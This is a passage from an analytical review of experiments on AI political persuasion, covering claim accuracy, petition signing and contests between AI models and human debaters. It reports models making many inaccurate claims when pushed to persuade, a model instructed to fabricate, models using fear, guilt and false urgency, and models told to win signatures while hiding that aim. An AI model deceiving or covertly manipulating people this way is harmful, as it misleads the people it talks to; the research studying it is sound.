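The information prompt made all four models in Study 3 less accurate. Each arrow in the table below shows the change from the other seven prompts to the information prompt. The numbers of accurate and inaccurate claims are approximate because they come from multiplying each model's average claim count by its average accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Accurate claims per conversation | Inaccurate claims per conversation |
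|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 89% → 84% | 2.6 → 9.2 | 0.3 → 1.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 82% → 72% | 6.8 → 16 | 1.5 → 6.2 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 78% → 62% | 7.3 → 17 | 2.1 → 11 |
| Grok-3 | 73% → 45% | 9.5 → 16 | 3.5 → 19 |

In Study 2, the same prompt took GPT-4.5 from 70% to 56%.

People who talked to an information-prompted model heard more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. With the newer GPT-4o, they heard about ten extra accurate claims and eight or nine extra inaccurate ones. So only a little over half of the extra claims were accurate, compared with 78% of the claims the model made under other prompts. For Grok-3, fewer than a third of the extra claims were accurate.

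Across the eight combinations of model and prompt in the table, accuracy falls almost steadily as the number of claims rises, from 89% at about 3 claims per conversation to 45% at about 35. A likely reason is that a model has a limited supply of well-established facts about a topic such as prison sentencing, and when prompted for more, it produces statements that sound specific but have little support. This would also help explain why the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which made three times as many claims as the August 2024 version under ordinary prompts, was 12.5 points less accurate.

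Some of the decline could come from the scoring. A model that makes 30 claims has to use obscure ones, and the scoring software may give a true claim a low score if it finds nothing about it online. The professionals' check does not rule this out, because the GPT-4o version they looked at made few claims per conversation.

The reward model, which picked the most promising of several draft replies, reduced accuracy much less. It made the Llama models more persuasive, while their accuracy fell by 2.2 points.

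Accuracy rose with two other changes. Supervised fine-tuning on successful conversations raised the Llama models' accuracy by 4.9 points and left their persuasiveness about the same. Many of the training conversations were by GPT-4o, so the Llama models may have learned to imitate a more accurate model. Model size is the more important of the two changes, because increasing it improved both persuasiveness and accuracy. Among models with the same post-training, each tenfold increase in training compute came with about 5 points more accuracy (2.3 to 7.8). Qwen1.5-0.5B was 40% accurate and Llama3-405B was 74%.

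### Cause or by-product

False claims might help to persuade people, because a persuader who invents evidence can always produce a statistic that exactly answers an objection, whereas real studies may not provide one. If the best models succeeded this way, making them truthful would make them less persuasive. Alternatively, persuasion may come from the number of claims, and errors may become more common as that number rises.

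Hackenburg and colleagues favour the by-product explanation, partly because of an extra group in Study 2, in which Llama3.1-405B received a version of the information prompt that explicitly told it to use fabricated information. Accuracy was 2.5 points lower (0.7 to 4.3) than with the ordinary information prompt, and the persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, with an interval from 1.7 points lower to 0.3 higher.

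This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the instruction to fabricate lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points. If each conversation contains ten claims, that is one more false claim in every four conversations. Even if false claims were twice as persuasive as true ones, adding 0.6 points each instead of 0.3, the average effect would rise by less than 0.1 points, too little to detect with a margin of error of about 1 point. The result does show that telling this model to fabricate did not make it much more persuasive. Properly testing whether falsehoods persuade would require a model that produced many more of them.

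The researchers also tested whether, across all their experimental conditions, those with more inaccurate claims moved opinion further, after adjusting for the total number of claims. Because the total is held fixed, the last column shows the estimated effect of replacing an accurate claim with an inaccurate one.

| Conversations | One more accurate claim | Swapping a true claim for a false one (95% interval) |
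|---|---|---|
| Study 1, first conversation | +1.21 | −3.45 (−4.05 to −2.86) |
| Study 1, second conversation | +0.43 | −0.20 (−4.07 to 3.66) |
| Study 2 | +0.49 | −0.35 (−0.89 to 0.18) |
| Study 3 | +0.31 | −0.30 (−0.51 to −0.08) |

None of the four estimates is evidence that false claims persuade better than true ones. Taken literally, the Study 3 figures would mean that false claims have no persuasive effect, since 0.31 − 0.30 is practically zero. But the researchers did not randomise accuracy, and other differences between models distort the comparison. The large negative figure in the first row presumably reflects the very small models, which made many mistakes and were also poor at every other aspect of persuasion. In Study 3, Grok-3 made by far the most inaccurate claims, and it may have persuaded less for other reasons.

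The institute's 2026 experiments with human persuaders suggest a different conclusion. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. If inaccurate claims had no persuasive effect, the number of accurate claims should have predicted persuasion better than the total did. But with only 13 groups, one or two unusual groups could explain the gap between the two percentages.

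Neither set of experiments gives any sign that false claims persuade better than true ones, but their results differ on whether false claims persuade at all. The by-product explanation is consistent with both results, but a campaign's incentive to be accurate depends on which is right. If false claims persuade as well as true ones, a campaign that only cares about winning has no reason to pay for fact-checking.

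### Whether persuasion has to cost accuracy

A comparison of two models in Study 3 suggests that the trade-off is not fixed. With the information prompt, GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o were equally persuasive, but GPT-4.5 was 10 points more accurate. It also made fewer claims and about 4 fewer errors per conversation.

If models become inaccurate because they run out of reliable facts, giving them more facts should help. A model could search the web before each reply. A developer could also change the reward model to reject any draft with a claim that fails a fact-check, then choose the most persuasive of the rest. The three studies tested neither system, and checking several drafts at every turn would make replies slower and more expensive.

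If a filter deleted the newer GPT-4o's roughly 11 inaccurate claims and left the other 17, the model's persuasive effect would fall by about 3 points, at 0.30 points per claim, if false claims persuade as well as true ones. If false claims do not persuade at all, the effect would not change. A filter that replaced each false claim with a true one might not reduce the effect in either case. Researchers could test this by giving a random half of participants the filtered version of the same model. This would also test the by-product explanation far better than instructing a model to fabricate.

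### All the methods together

A campaign that wanted to win would combine the best model, prompt and post-training with any personal data it had. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of this combination from conversations they had already collected. They used a random forest, as in the analysis of claim counts, to predict the opinion change in each experimental condition, and picked the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. Then they measured how far those 500 people's opinions had moved compared with the control group.

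The prediction for each conversation came from a forest trained without that conversation, and it depended only on the experimental condition. If the researchers had picked the 500 people who changed their minds the most, the estimate would have been far too high, because it would have included everyone whose rating jumped by chance.

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
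| Effect, all participants | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Effect, people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Inaccurate claims | 16% | 30% |

In this analysis, an average of 16% of the claims in a conversation are inaccurate, compared with 19% of all claims taken together. The figure is probably lower because the analysis leaves out the first conversation of Study 1 and its many small models.

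The share of inaccurate claims roughly doubles, but their number rises much more, from about 1 per conversation to nearly 7. The number of accurate claims also rises, from about 5 to 16.

The 15.9-point effect is barely higher than the 15.5 points GPT-4.5 achieved with the information prompt. Someone in spring 2025 could therefore have got nearly the whole effect by giving a commercial model one paragraph of instructions. The extra post-training and personal data seem to have added very little.

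### What listeners noticed

People in the 2026 experiments were poor at telling when their conversation partner was inaccurate, which makes the errors matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues asked them whether the partner had "lied or made things up", and compared the answers with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, which means that accuracy accounted for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in people's suspicions.

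People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, which is another reason to doubt the learning ratings in the 2025 studies as a measure of information.

The question about lying is an imperfect test of whether people notice inaccurate claims. Someone can think a figure is wrong without accusing the other person of making it up, and people paid for a short chat have little reason to look anything up. Outside the study, a voter who hears a surprising claim about local hospitals might check it later or mention it to a friend who works in one. Still, a correlation this close to zero suggests that listeners are unlikely to penalize an inaccurate persuader during the conversation. The researchers conclude that accuracy therefore depends mostly on the people who build and deploy the model.

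### When people ask the questions

In all these experiments, the model had instructions to persuade. Most people who discuss politics with a chatbot presumably start the conversation themselves to learn something. Members of the institute studied this use in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). Hackenburg was a joint lead author.

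The researchers first surveyed 2,499 British adults in the four days after the general election of 4 July 2024. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about current affairs or politics, or 13% of eligible voters. The paper describes this as seeking information relevant to their electoral choice in the week before the election. But the survey question covered four weeks and any British current affairs, so fewer than 13% may have been looking for help with their vote.

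In the experiment, 1,147 people recruited through Prolific rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale. The true statements came from reports by think tanks with a range of political leanings. Each person then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. About half used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral) and the rest used a search engine. Each person's other two topics served as a comparison.

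People's beliefs became slightly more accurate after using either a chatbot or a search engine. On the seven-point scale, chatbot users' agreement rose by 0.13 points for the true statements and fell by 0.18 for the false ones. For search engine users, it rose by 0.08 and fell by 0.10. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for search engine users.

The title's "as effectively" is a little too strong. In the researchers' statistical model, research improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones by 0.26 units, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. Showing that the two methods are equivalent would require the whole interval to fit inside that range. Luettgau and colleagues instead cite the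 fact that the range fits inside the interval as support for equivalence, which gets the test backwards. The data are consistent with chatbots being anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. They do make it unlikely that research with a chatbot left people worse informed than no research.

In a further experiment with 1,711 people, some participants used a GPT-4o instructed to be persuasive, others used one instructed to support whatever the user already believed, and others used an ordinary one. All three groups learned about the same amount on average. This doesn't necessarily contradict the persuasion studies, because the persuasive version argued for a side chosen at random. If it pushed some people towards a false statement and others away from it, the two effects would cancel out in the average, even if both were large. The result therefore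 doesn't show that a persuader who always argues for the same falsehood would be harmless.

The models in this study date from 2024 and could not search the web, which most chatbots can now do. Many search engines now put an AI-written summary above the results, so the choice between a chatbot and a search engine is less clear than it was.

### Compared with what?

Tappin, a joint lead author of the *Science* paper, argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that nobody can call a chatbot harmful without saying what it replaces. Tappin compares this with drug trials, where a drug that beats a placebo may be no better than the treatment patients would otherwise have had. Similarly, chatbots improve people's knowledge compared with no research, seem to do about as well as a web search, and have had mixed results against material written by scientific experts.

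The alternative to a persuasive chatbot is whatever a political campaign would have done without it, such as sending an email, buying a video advertisement, knocking on the door, or not reaching the voter at all. Ordinary political advertising is full of spin and selective evidence, so persuasive chatbots, though well short of completely accurate, could still leave voters no worse informed than the advertisements they replace.

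The argument also bears on the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits manipulative or deceptive AI techniques that cause significant harm by leading people to decisions they would not otherwise have made. Tappin points out that neither the law nor its guidelines seem to specify what "otherwise" means. A regulator could compare a persuasive chatbot with no contact at all, a more neutral version of the same chatbot, or a leaflet, and might reach a different verdict depending on which it chose.

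Tappin is right that the comparison matters, but the essay gives no figure for the accuracy of political advertising, so it does not show how the comparison would turn out. Researchers could score leaflets, speeches and broadcasts with the same software. The nearest evidence comes from the institute's contests between AI models and human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues report that some models were more accurate than the people and others far less accurate, so the answer may depend on which model a campaign picks.

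Chatbots also may not replace advertisements one for one. If a campaign adds a chatbot to its existing advertisements, voters hear the chatbot's false claims as well as those in the advertisements. A conversation also has room for more claims than a 30-second video, which can fit perhaps three. Even if all three were false, the video would contain fewer than half as many inaccurate claims as one of the most persuasive AI conversations, though the conversation would also include about 16 accurate ones.

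## April 2026: from changed opinions to petitions and donations

The experiments of 2024 and 2025 measured what people said they thought about a policy. Campaigns usually want more, such as a signature, a donation or a vote. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, a preprint of April 2026 that *PNAS* published in October, Kobi Hackenburg, Luke Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a conversation with AI can lead people to sign petitions and donate money. They ran one experiment with 8,000 British adults in September 2025 and another with 9,950 in March 2026. The 17,950 responses came from 14,779 people, so about 3,200 apparently took part in both.

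### How the researchers counted a signature

Software assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, run by British charities and campaign groups. Two of the petitions changed between the studies, which makes ten in all. They included a Woodland Trust petition to protect trees, one from Refugee Action to let asylum seekers work, and one from Liberty against facial recognition. None was for a distinctively conservative cause, so the results may not apply equally to the whole political spectrum. The procedure then ran as follows:

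1. Participants rated their support for the petition and for the organisation behind it on seven-point scales.
2. They chatted with a commercial model for two to ten turns. For most people, the model had instructions to get them to sign the petition without revealing that aim. The control group talked about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners.
3. They rated the petition and the organisation again.
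4. The survey asked whether they wished to sign. Those who did could open the petition's website, enter their first name, last name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation, and click "Sign this petition".
5. The researchers explained the purpose of the study.

People could give up at any point, and only those who clicked the final button counted as having signed. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average, slightly less than in the 2025 experiments.

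### More signatures, and a little more money

The table shows the difference between people who talked to a persuasive model and the control group.

| Action | Study 1, September 2025 | Study 2, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Giving part of their own bonus to the organisation | +4.9% of the bonus | Not measured |
| Clicking to raise money for the organisation | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |
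| Directing charity money to the organisation instead of elsewhere | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |

A seven-minute chat in Study 2 produced about 20 extra signatures per hundred people. Drop-out was 4.0% in Study 1 and 2.9% in Study 2, which is too low to explain effects of this size.

The larger effect in Study 2 came partly from new instructions designed to get people to act. But both studies used the information prompt, which had worked best for changing opinions, and its effect on signing rose from about 12 to 16 points. More than half of the increase therefore occurred without a change of strategy. Newer models, different petitions or different participants could have contributed.

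The effects on money were much smaller. Participants in Study 1 received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could donate any part of it. A persuasive conversation raised the average donation by 8p, or by 12p among people with a bonus of £2 or £4. In the clicking task, each click earned 3p for the organisation, up to 100 clicks, so the 2.3 extra clicks were worth about 7p. That effect came partly from a petition on child poverty and was no longer statistically significant without that petition.

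At the end of Study 1, participants could also redirect the money they had raised to GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. People who had talked to a persuasive model were more likely to leave the money with the original cause. In Study 2, participants chose where to send 25p that the researchers provided. These choices show which causes participants preferred, but they cost the participants nothing.

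Opinions also changed, though apparently less than in 2025. In Study 2, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were 25 points on a 0–100 scale, as in the earlier worked example, that would be about 4 points, less than half of the 9.4-point average in the 2025 conversations. Support for causes such as protecting trees may have had less room to rise. The 4 and the 19.7 measure different things, a distance on a scale and a number of people, so they don't show that AI moves actions more easily than opinions.

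### Eight strategies for getting people to act

Study 2 gave about 1,000 people to each of eight strategies and about 2,000 to the control group.

| Strategy | Instruction to the model | Effect on signing, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among the seven strategies below | +23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how they will act | +21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Move from shared values to a stated intention, then to a pledge | +20.6 |
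| Emotional activation | Use vivid images and injustice to arouse empathy and outrage | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Impact information | Give evidence that individual actions lead to measurable results | 16.2 to 20.6 |
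| Issue information (the information prompt) | Present new facts, research and expert findings about the issue | +16.2 |

The four strategies with a range averaged about 19 points. All eight clearly worked, but the order in the middle of the table is unreliable. With 1,000 people per strategy, the margin of error on the difference between any two is 3 or 4 points. The combined strategy's lead over the information prompt is well outside that margin, while its lead over implementation intentions is not.

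In 2025, a model that could choose among several strategies changed opinions less than one told to use facts. In the April 2026 study, the combined strategy got the most petition signatures, and the information prompt got the fewest despite being among the best at changing opinions. According to the abstract, all eight strategies outperformed the one most effective at changing attitudes, but at most seven could have, because that strategy was one of the eight.

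The information prompt still achieved about 80% of the other strategies' average effect. A campaign that chose it based on opinion studies would have collected about 4 fewer signatures per hundred conversations than the average for the other strategies, and 7.5 fewer than with the combined strategy.

### Do the conditions that change minds also get signatures?

The researchers' central finding is that effects on opinion and effects on action were unrelated. They checked whether the experimental conditions that moved opinion most also produced the most signatures. Across the 15 conditions in Study 1, which combined five models with three kinds of persuasive instruction, the correlation was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in Study 2, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

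Correlations based on so few conditions are very imprecise. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from −0.47 to 0.55 for Study 1's correlation of 0.05 across 15 conditions, and from −0.60 to 0.79 for Study 2's correlation of 0.18 across eight. To be statistically significant, the correlation would have had to exceed about 0.51 in Study 1 and 0.71 in Study 2. If the true correlation was the same in both studies, pooling them gives an estimate of 0.09, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.51. A strong positive relationship is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is possible.

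Errors in the measured effects also pull a correlation towards zero, especially when the true effects are close together. In Study 1, each condition had only about 430 people, so the share who signed had a margin of error of up to 5 points, and differences of 2 or 3 points between conditions would have been hard to detect. In Study 2, a test of whether the eight strategies differed gave a statistic of 22.4, when chance alone would give about 7. Roughly a third of the variation in signing between strategies was therefore noise. With that much noise, even a perfect relationship between opinion and signing would produce an expected correlation of only about √0.69, or 0.83, and the upper end of the interval for Study 2 is close to that.

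The same people supplied both measurements, so a condition that happened to get more agreeable participants should have scored higher on both, which would push the correlation up. The researchers still found no correlation, which is one reason to favour their reading. But the abstract's wording, "no evidence of a correlation", is safer than the claim elsewhere in the preprint that the effects "are uncorrelated".

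### Better evidence that the two differ

The information prompt provides a more convincing test because it doesn't depend on a handful of averages. In Study 1, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200. If signing followed opinion, the information prompt should also have produced many more signatures, but it raised the signing rate by 12 points and the random prompts raised it by 13. In Study 2, the signing rate was about 4 points lower with the information prompt than with the other seven strategies, a gap roughly three times its standard error.

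Participants' ratings of how much they had learned show the same pattern. Across conditions, the ratings correlated at 0.87 with the effect on opinion and −0.15 with the effect on signing in Study 1, and at 0.85 and −0.16 in Study 2. The 95% intervals for Study 1, about 0.64 to 0.96 and −0.62 to 0.39, do not overlap, so fifteen conditions were enough to detect a strong relationship where one existed. The analysis was exploratory in Study 1, but the researchers preregistered it for Study 2. As in 2025, the ratings are a poor measure of actual learning, but this does not explain why they did not track the effect on signing.

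So the 2025 explanation that persuasion depends heavily on the number of claims probably applies much more to opinions than to signing petitions. What drives signing is less clear. All eight strategies worked, so the common element may have been a direct and friendly request from a persistent conversation partner. The researchers suggest that the main obstacle for AI that tries to change behaviour may be getting people to talk to it at all, and that the choice of technique may matter less.

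### Persuasion and mobilisation

Political scientists distinguish between persuasion, which changes people's minds, and mobilisation, which gets people to act on views they already hold. For example, a campaign tries to persuade voters when it sends out leaflets arguing for its candidate, and mobilises them when it drives loyal supporters to the polling station.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found this division in their own data. The effects on opinion were concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, and the effects on action among people who did. A robustness check indicated that a ceiling effect, in which strong supporters had no room to rise on the seven-point scale, did not account for the pattern.

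An invented example shows how a model can change someone's opinion without getting them to act, or get them to act without changing their opinion. Suppose someone rates the facial recognition petition at 2 out of 7, and moves to 4 after the model describes wrongful arrests. That is a large change, but someone who is neutral has little reason to sign. Another participant starts at 7 but has never heard of the petition. A model that asks this person to sign today may get a signature without changing their opinion. Facts help with the sceptic, while a plan or a pledge may help more with the supporter, so the best instructions for the model may differ between the two.

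The labels for these two groups are imprecise. In Study 1, the researchers counted people as prior supporters only if they scored above 5, so the other group included people at 5, who already leaned towards the petition. The analyses were also exploratory. And because everything happened in one sitting, the experiments could miss a delayed effect, in which someone persuaded today is easier to mobilise next month.

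### What carries over from studies of opinion

Most of the comparisons in the 2025 experiments, such as conversations against written messages or larger models against smaller ones, measured only opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues warn that such rankings may be misleading about behaviour. They have shown this directly for the information prompt, but the two studies don't establish whether the rankings for personalisation, model size and post-training would also change. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues used the impact information strategy in a fundraising contest with professional canvassers, and wrote more cautiously that effects on opinions and behaviour "can be uncorrelated".

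The warning matters most when a campaign needs people to do something they might not otherwise bother to do. If someone is certain to vote in a referendum, a change in their opinion could directly change their vote, so an opinion rating may be a better guide to how they will vote than a petition. The finding also concerns differences between experimental conditions, so it does not show that a person's opinion has no influence on whether they sign.

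Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, separately tested effects on beliefs and actions. Its paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), covers 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the public policy part of the study, participants either discussed an issue with Gemini 3 Pro or turned over cards with one-sided arguments. Compared with the cards, the conversations changed more beliefs and made more people willing to sign a petition on the model's side, but had no significant effect on donations.

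This result is weaker evidence about petitions than it looks. Each participant saw a petition that matched their final opinion, so only those who ended up on the model's side were offered a petition for that side. A change in belief could therefore raise the petition figure even if people's willingness to sign petitions stayed the same. In the institute's experiments, by contrast, a participant's opinion did not affect which petition they saw. The DeepMind petitions were also anonymous and the non-profit groups were invented, although participants did not know that.

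Akbulut and colleagues also found that technique mattered little for policy issues. When they told the model to use tactics such as fear, guilt and false urgency, the share of its replies with at least one such tactic rose from 8.8% to 30.3%. But it didn't change beliefs or actions significantly more than a model that was only given a side to argue for. Indian participants were more willing than others to commit to action on policy, although their beliefs strengthened less often. That comparison includes people who only saw the cards, so it may reflect a general difference in willingness to sign petitions and donate rather than in the effect of AI.

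### Cheap actions in a paid survey

Signing a petition with a name and email address is better evidence of persuasion than a rating on a slider, because signers receive emails from a real organisation. People may still sign out of politeness towards the researchers, since the request comes straight after a conversation that praised the petition. The researchers did not store the names and email addresses, so they could not check how many were genuine or how many people unsubscribed the following week.

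The actions were also easy. Signing took a minute at most, and the average extra donation was 8p from money participants had just received. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to more demanding behaviour, such as getting vaccinated or changing one's diet. The small effects on donations and clicking suggest caution about expecting similar results for anything that requires much money or effort.

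As in the 2025 experiments, the researchers paid people to have the conversation, and the UK AI Security Institute says it is unclear how much they would do so voluntarily. Simon (2026) goes further in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calling persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult part.

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) offers a rough comparison. It examined 1.5 million petitions on Change.org, which had added a tool for writing petitions with AI. The tool changed the text of the petitions but did not make them more successful. This doesn't contradict the institute's result, because nobody in the petition study had a conversation with a persuader, but it suggests that AI may make little difference if it only writes the appeal.

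Neither of the institute's experiments included a group that only read a short written request to sign. The control group talked about a topic such as recycling, so the 12.8 and 19.7 points include whatever effect any appeal for the petition would have had. Most of the people who acted were already supporters, so a two-line reminder might have collected many of the same signatures without a seven-minute conversation.

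## June 2026: AI against debaters and professional canvassers

The institute's experiments up to April 2026 compared AI persuaders with harmless chats, written messages and other AI persuaders, but not with human persuaders. Between 16 October 2025 and 13 May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments in which listeners chatted with either an AI or a human persuader. The final data cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners. The 295 human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to world debating champions. The researchers released the results in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. A November revision added "in text-based dialogue" to the title, which made it more accurate because no one in the experiments spoke aloud.

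### Earlier contests with lay persuaders

Earlier contests had mostly used untrained people. In the winter of 2023–24, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had 820 Americans debate online for about ten minutes against GPT-4 or each other. When GPT-4 had demographic facts about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more afterwards were 82% higher than in debates between two people. Without those facts the advantage was 21%, which was not statistically significant. The published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), covers 900 people and puts the first result in a friendlier form: when GPT-4 and a human debater were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 did better 64.4% of the time. (That is the same as odds of 1.81 to 1, since 1.81 / 2.81 = 0.644.)

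The human debaters in that experiment earned nothing extra for winning. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid persuaders to steer people towards a given answer in a quiz, and paid the quiz takers for correct answers. Quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead was larger when it argued for a wrong answer (45.7% against 35.4%) than for a right one (88.6% against 85.1%). Its influence declined over the ten questions, as people found out its advice was unreliable.

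*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, an experiment with 4,955 people, had already tested GPT-4 against human persuasion experts using single written messages. It found that GPT-4 rivalled the experts and beat them on some American political issues. Nobody had yet compared AI with strong human persuaders in the same kind of live conversation.

### Matching people in real time

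Each listener first rated one of ten policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. The positions included abolishing the two-child benefit cap, keeping the monarchy and raising the state pension age. Software then randomly assigned the listener to an AI persuader, a human persuader or the control group, which chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. The researchers did not tell listeners whether their partner was a person or an AI. They opened the website for four hours at a time and had the human persuaders log in and wait, so that one would be available when a listener arrived.

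The two sides took strict turns. As in 2025, listeners could leave after two turns or continue for up to ten, and then rated the policy again. A typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes. Listeners could return for up to four more sessions, each on a new issue.

The AI persuaders came from four companies: OpenAI (ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4), Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6), Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and xAI (Grok 4.20). In the three experiments on opinions, every model used the information prompt that had worked best in 2025.

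| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, and £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, plus about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, plus about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of live practice | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
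| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

In every class except the random laypeople, the four best persuaders also won prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. Tournament winners and debaters had good reason to try, because their pay per conversation depended on how persuasive they were compared with AI.

The tournament had four rounds over three weeks. It began with 1,154 Prolific workers, who held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of listeners, and only the most persuasive advanced from each round. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to face AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and included four world champions and 11 continental champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions everyone would argue for, and picked those they expected to do well with.

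The elite debaters moved opinion 3.6 points further than random laypeople did, but AI's lead over the debaters was larger than that. The debaters achieved about two thirds of AI's effect. Among listeners who opposed the policy at first, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a person, depending on the type of persuader.

The canvassers' result is harder to interpret. They had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers, yet did about as well as the tournament winners. But their experience came from working for a fundraising firm, and in this test they argued about pensions and Ukraine by typing. They also had no paid research time, could not choose the issues and received no bonus per conversation.

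AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially supported the policy less (8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial support and 3.7 at the 75th), perhaps partly because supporters had less room to move. It was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

Drop-out is a bigger concern here than in the 2025 experiments. About 5% of matched listeners in the first experiment and 4% in the second left without giving a final rating, and fewer left the AI and control groups than the human groups. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore calculated Lee bounds, which remove the extra people from the group that kept more, under the least and most favourable assumptions about who those people were. AI remained more persuasive even under the least favourable assumption.

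### Did any individual beat AI?

Because an average can hide a few very persuasive people, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments. This gave 318 estimates, with the 43 debaters who took part in both experiments counted twice. None exceeded the average for AI. The highest, for a debater in the second experiment, was 9.9 points, which was 4.0 points below AI.

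That sounds more decisive than it is. A debater in the first experiment had only about 18 conversations, and a random layperson about eight, so luck has a large influence on anyone's average. The statistical model deals with this by pulling each person's estimate towards the average of their class. Suppose that a debater's conversations averaged 16 points in a class that averaged 8. If luck gives such averages a standard deviation of 3 points, and true ability in the class has one of 1.5, the model keeps only

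1.5² / (1.5² + 3²) = 20%

of the 8-point excess and puts this debater at 9.6. Someone who really was as good as AI could easily have ended up below it.

When the researchers ran the analysis without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI. Chance alone would have produced about 16 if every persuader had been AI's equal. So people who can match AI in this setting must be rare, but the data can't rule out one or two. The researchers put the chance that a new persuader from any of these classes would beat AI at less than 1 in 1,000. This figure relies on an assumed distribution of ability, and a sample of a few hundred people provides little evidence about the extreme end of that distribution.

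### Coaching the debaters

In board games, people have improved by studying the AI that beat them. To see whether the same would happen in persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back, and 43 of the 56 returned. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters used a tool that let them argue with the AI and read its instructions. It also showed them how much each of their past conversations had changed the listener's opinion, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

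After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, a rise of 54%. Their persuasive effect rose by an estimated 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), so it may not have risen at all. In the analysis pooling the two experiments, the debaters trailed AI by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points (2.5 to 5.7) after it.

All the debaters who returned were coached, so even a real improvement could have come from extra practice rather than the coaching. One day of training is also a weak test of what people can learn, since these debaters had spent nearly nine years on average learning to argue in another format.

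### Slowing AI down

Coaching could not make the debaters type faster. In the first experiment, their replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly.

The second experiment therefore included a limited AI, held to about 51 words and 92 seconds per reply. The delay was easy to program, but the models obeyed instructions about length only loosely, and some consistently wrote too much. The researchers solved this by setting a new target each day. If E is the average length they wanted, M the model's average so far and p the share of the data already collected, the next target was

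(E − pM) / (1 − p).

For example, a model that had averaged 60 words by the halfway point would get a target of (51 − 30) / 0.5 = 42 words for the rest, which would bring its overall average to 51.

With these limits, AI lost its lead over the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points, with an interval of about 1.7 either way. The ordinary AI moved opinion 4.2 points further (2.8 to 5.5) than the limited version. Conversations with both versions lasted about six and a half turns, so listeners did not lose patience with the slower one.

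### From 37 claims to 12

The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues associated each additional claim with 0.30 points of persuasion, which would predict a loss of 7.5 points from removing 25 claims. The actual loss was 4.2 points, and even the top of its interval, 5.5, was well below the prediction.

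A logarithmic relation, in which each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount, fits better. To produce a drop of 4.2 points, the effect has to rise by

4.2 / ln(37 / 12) ≈ 3.7 points

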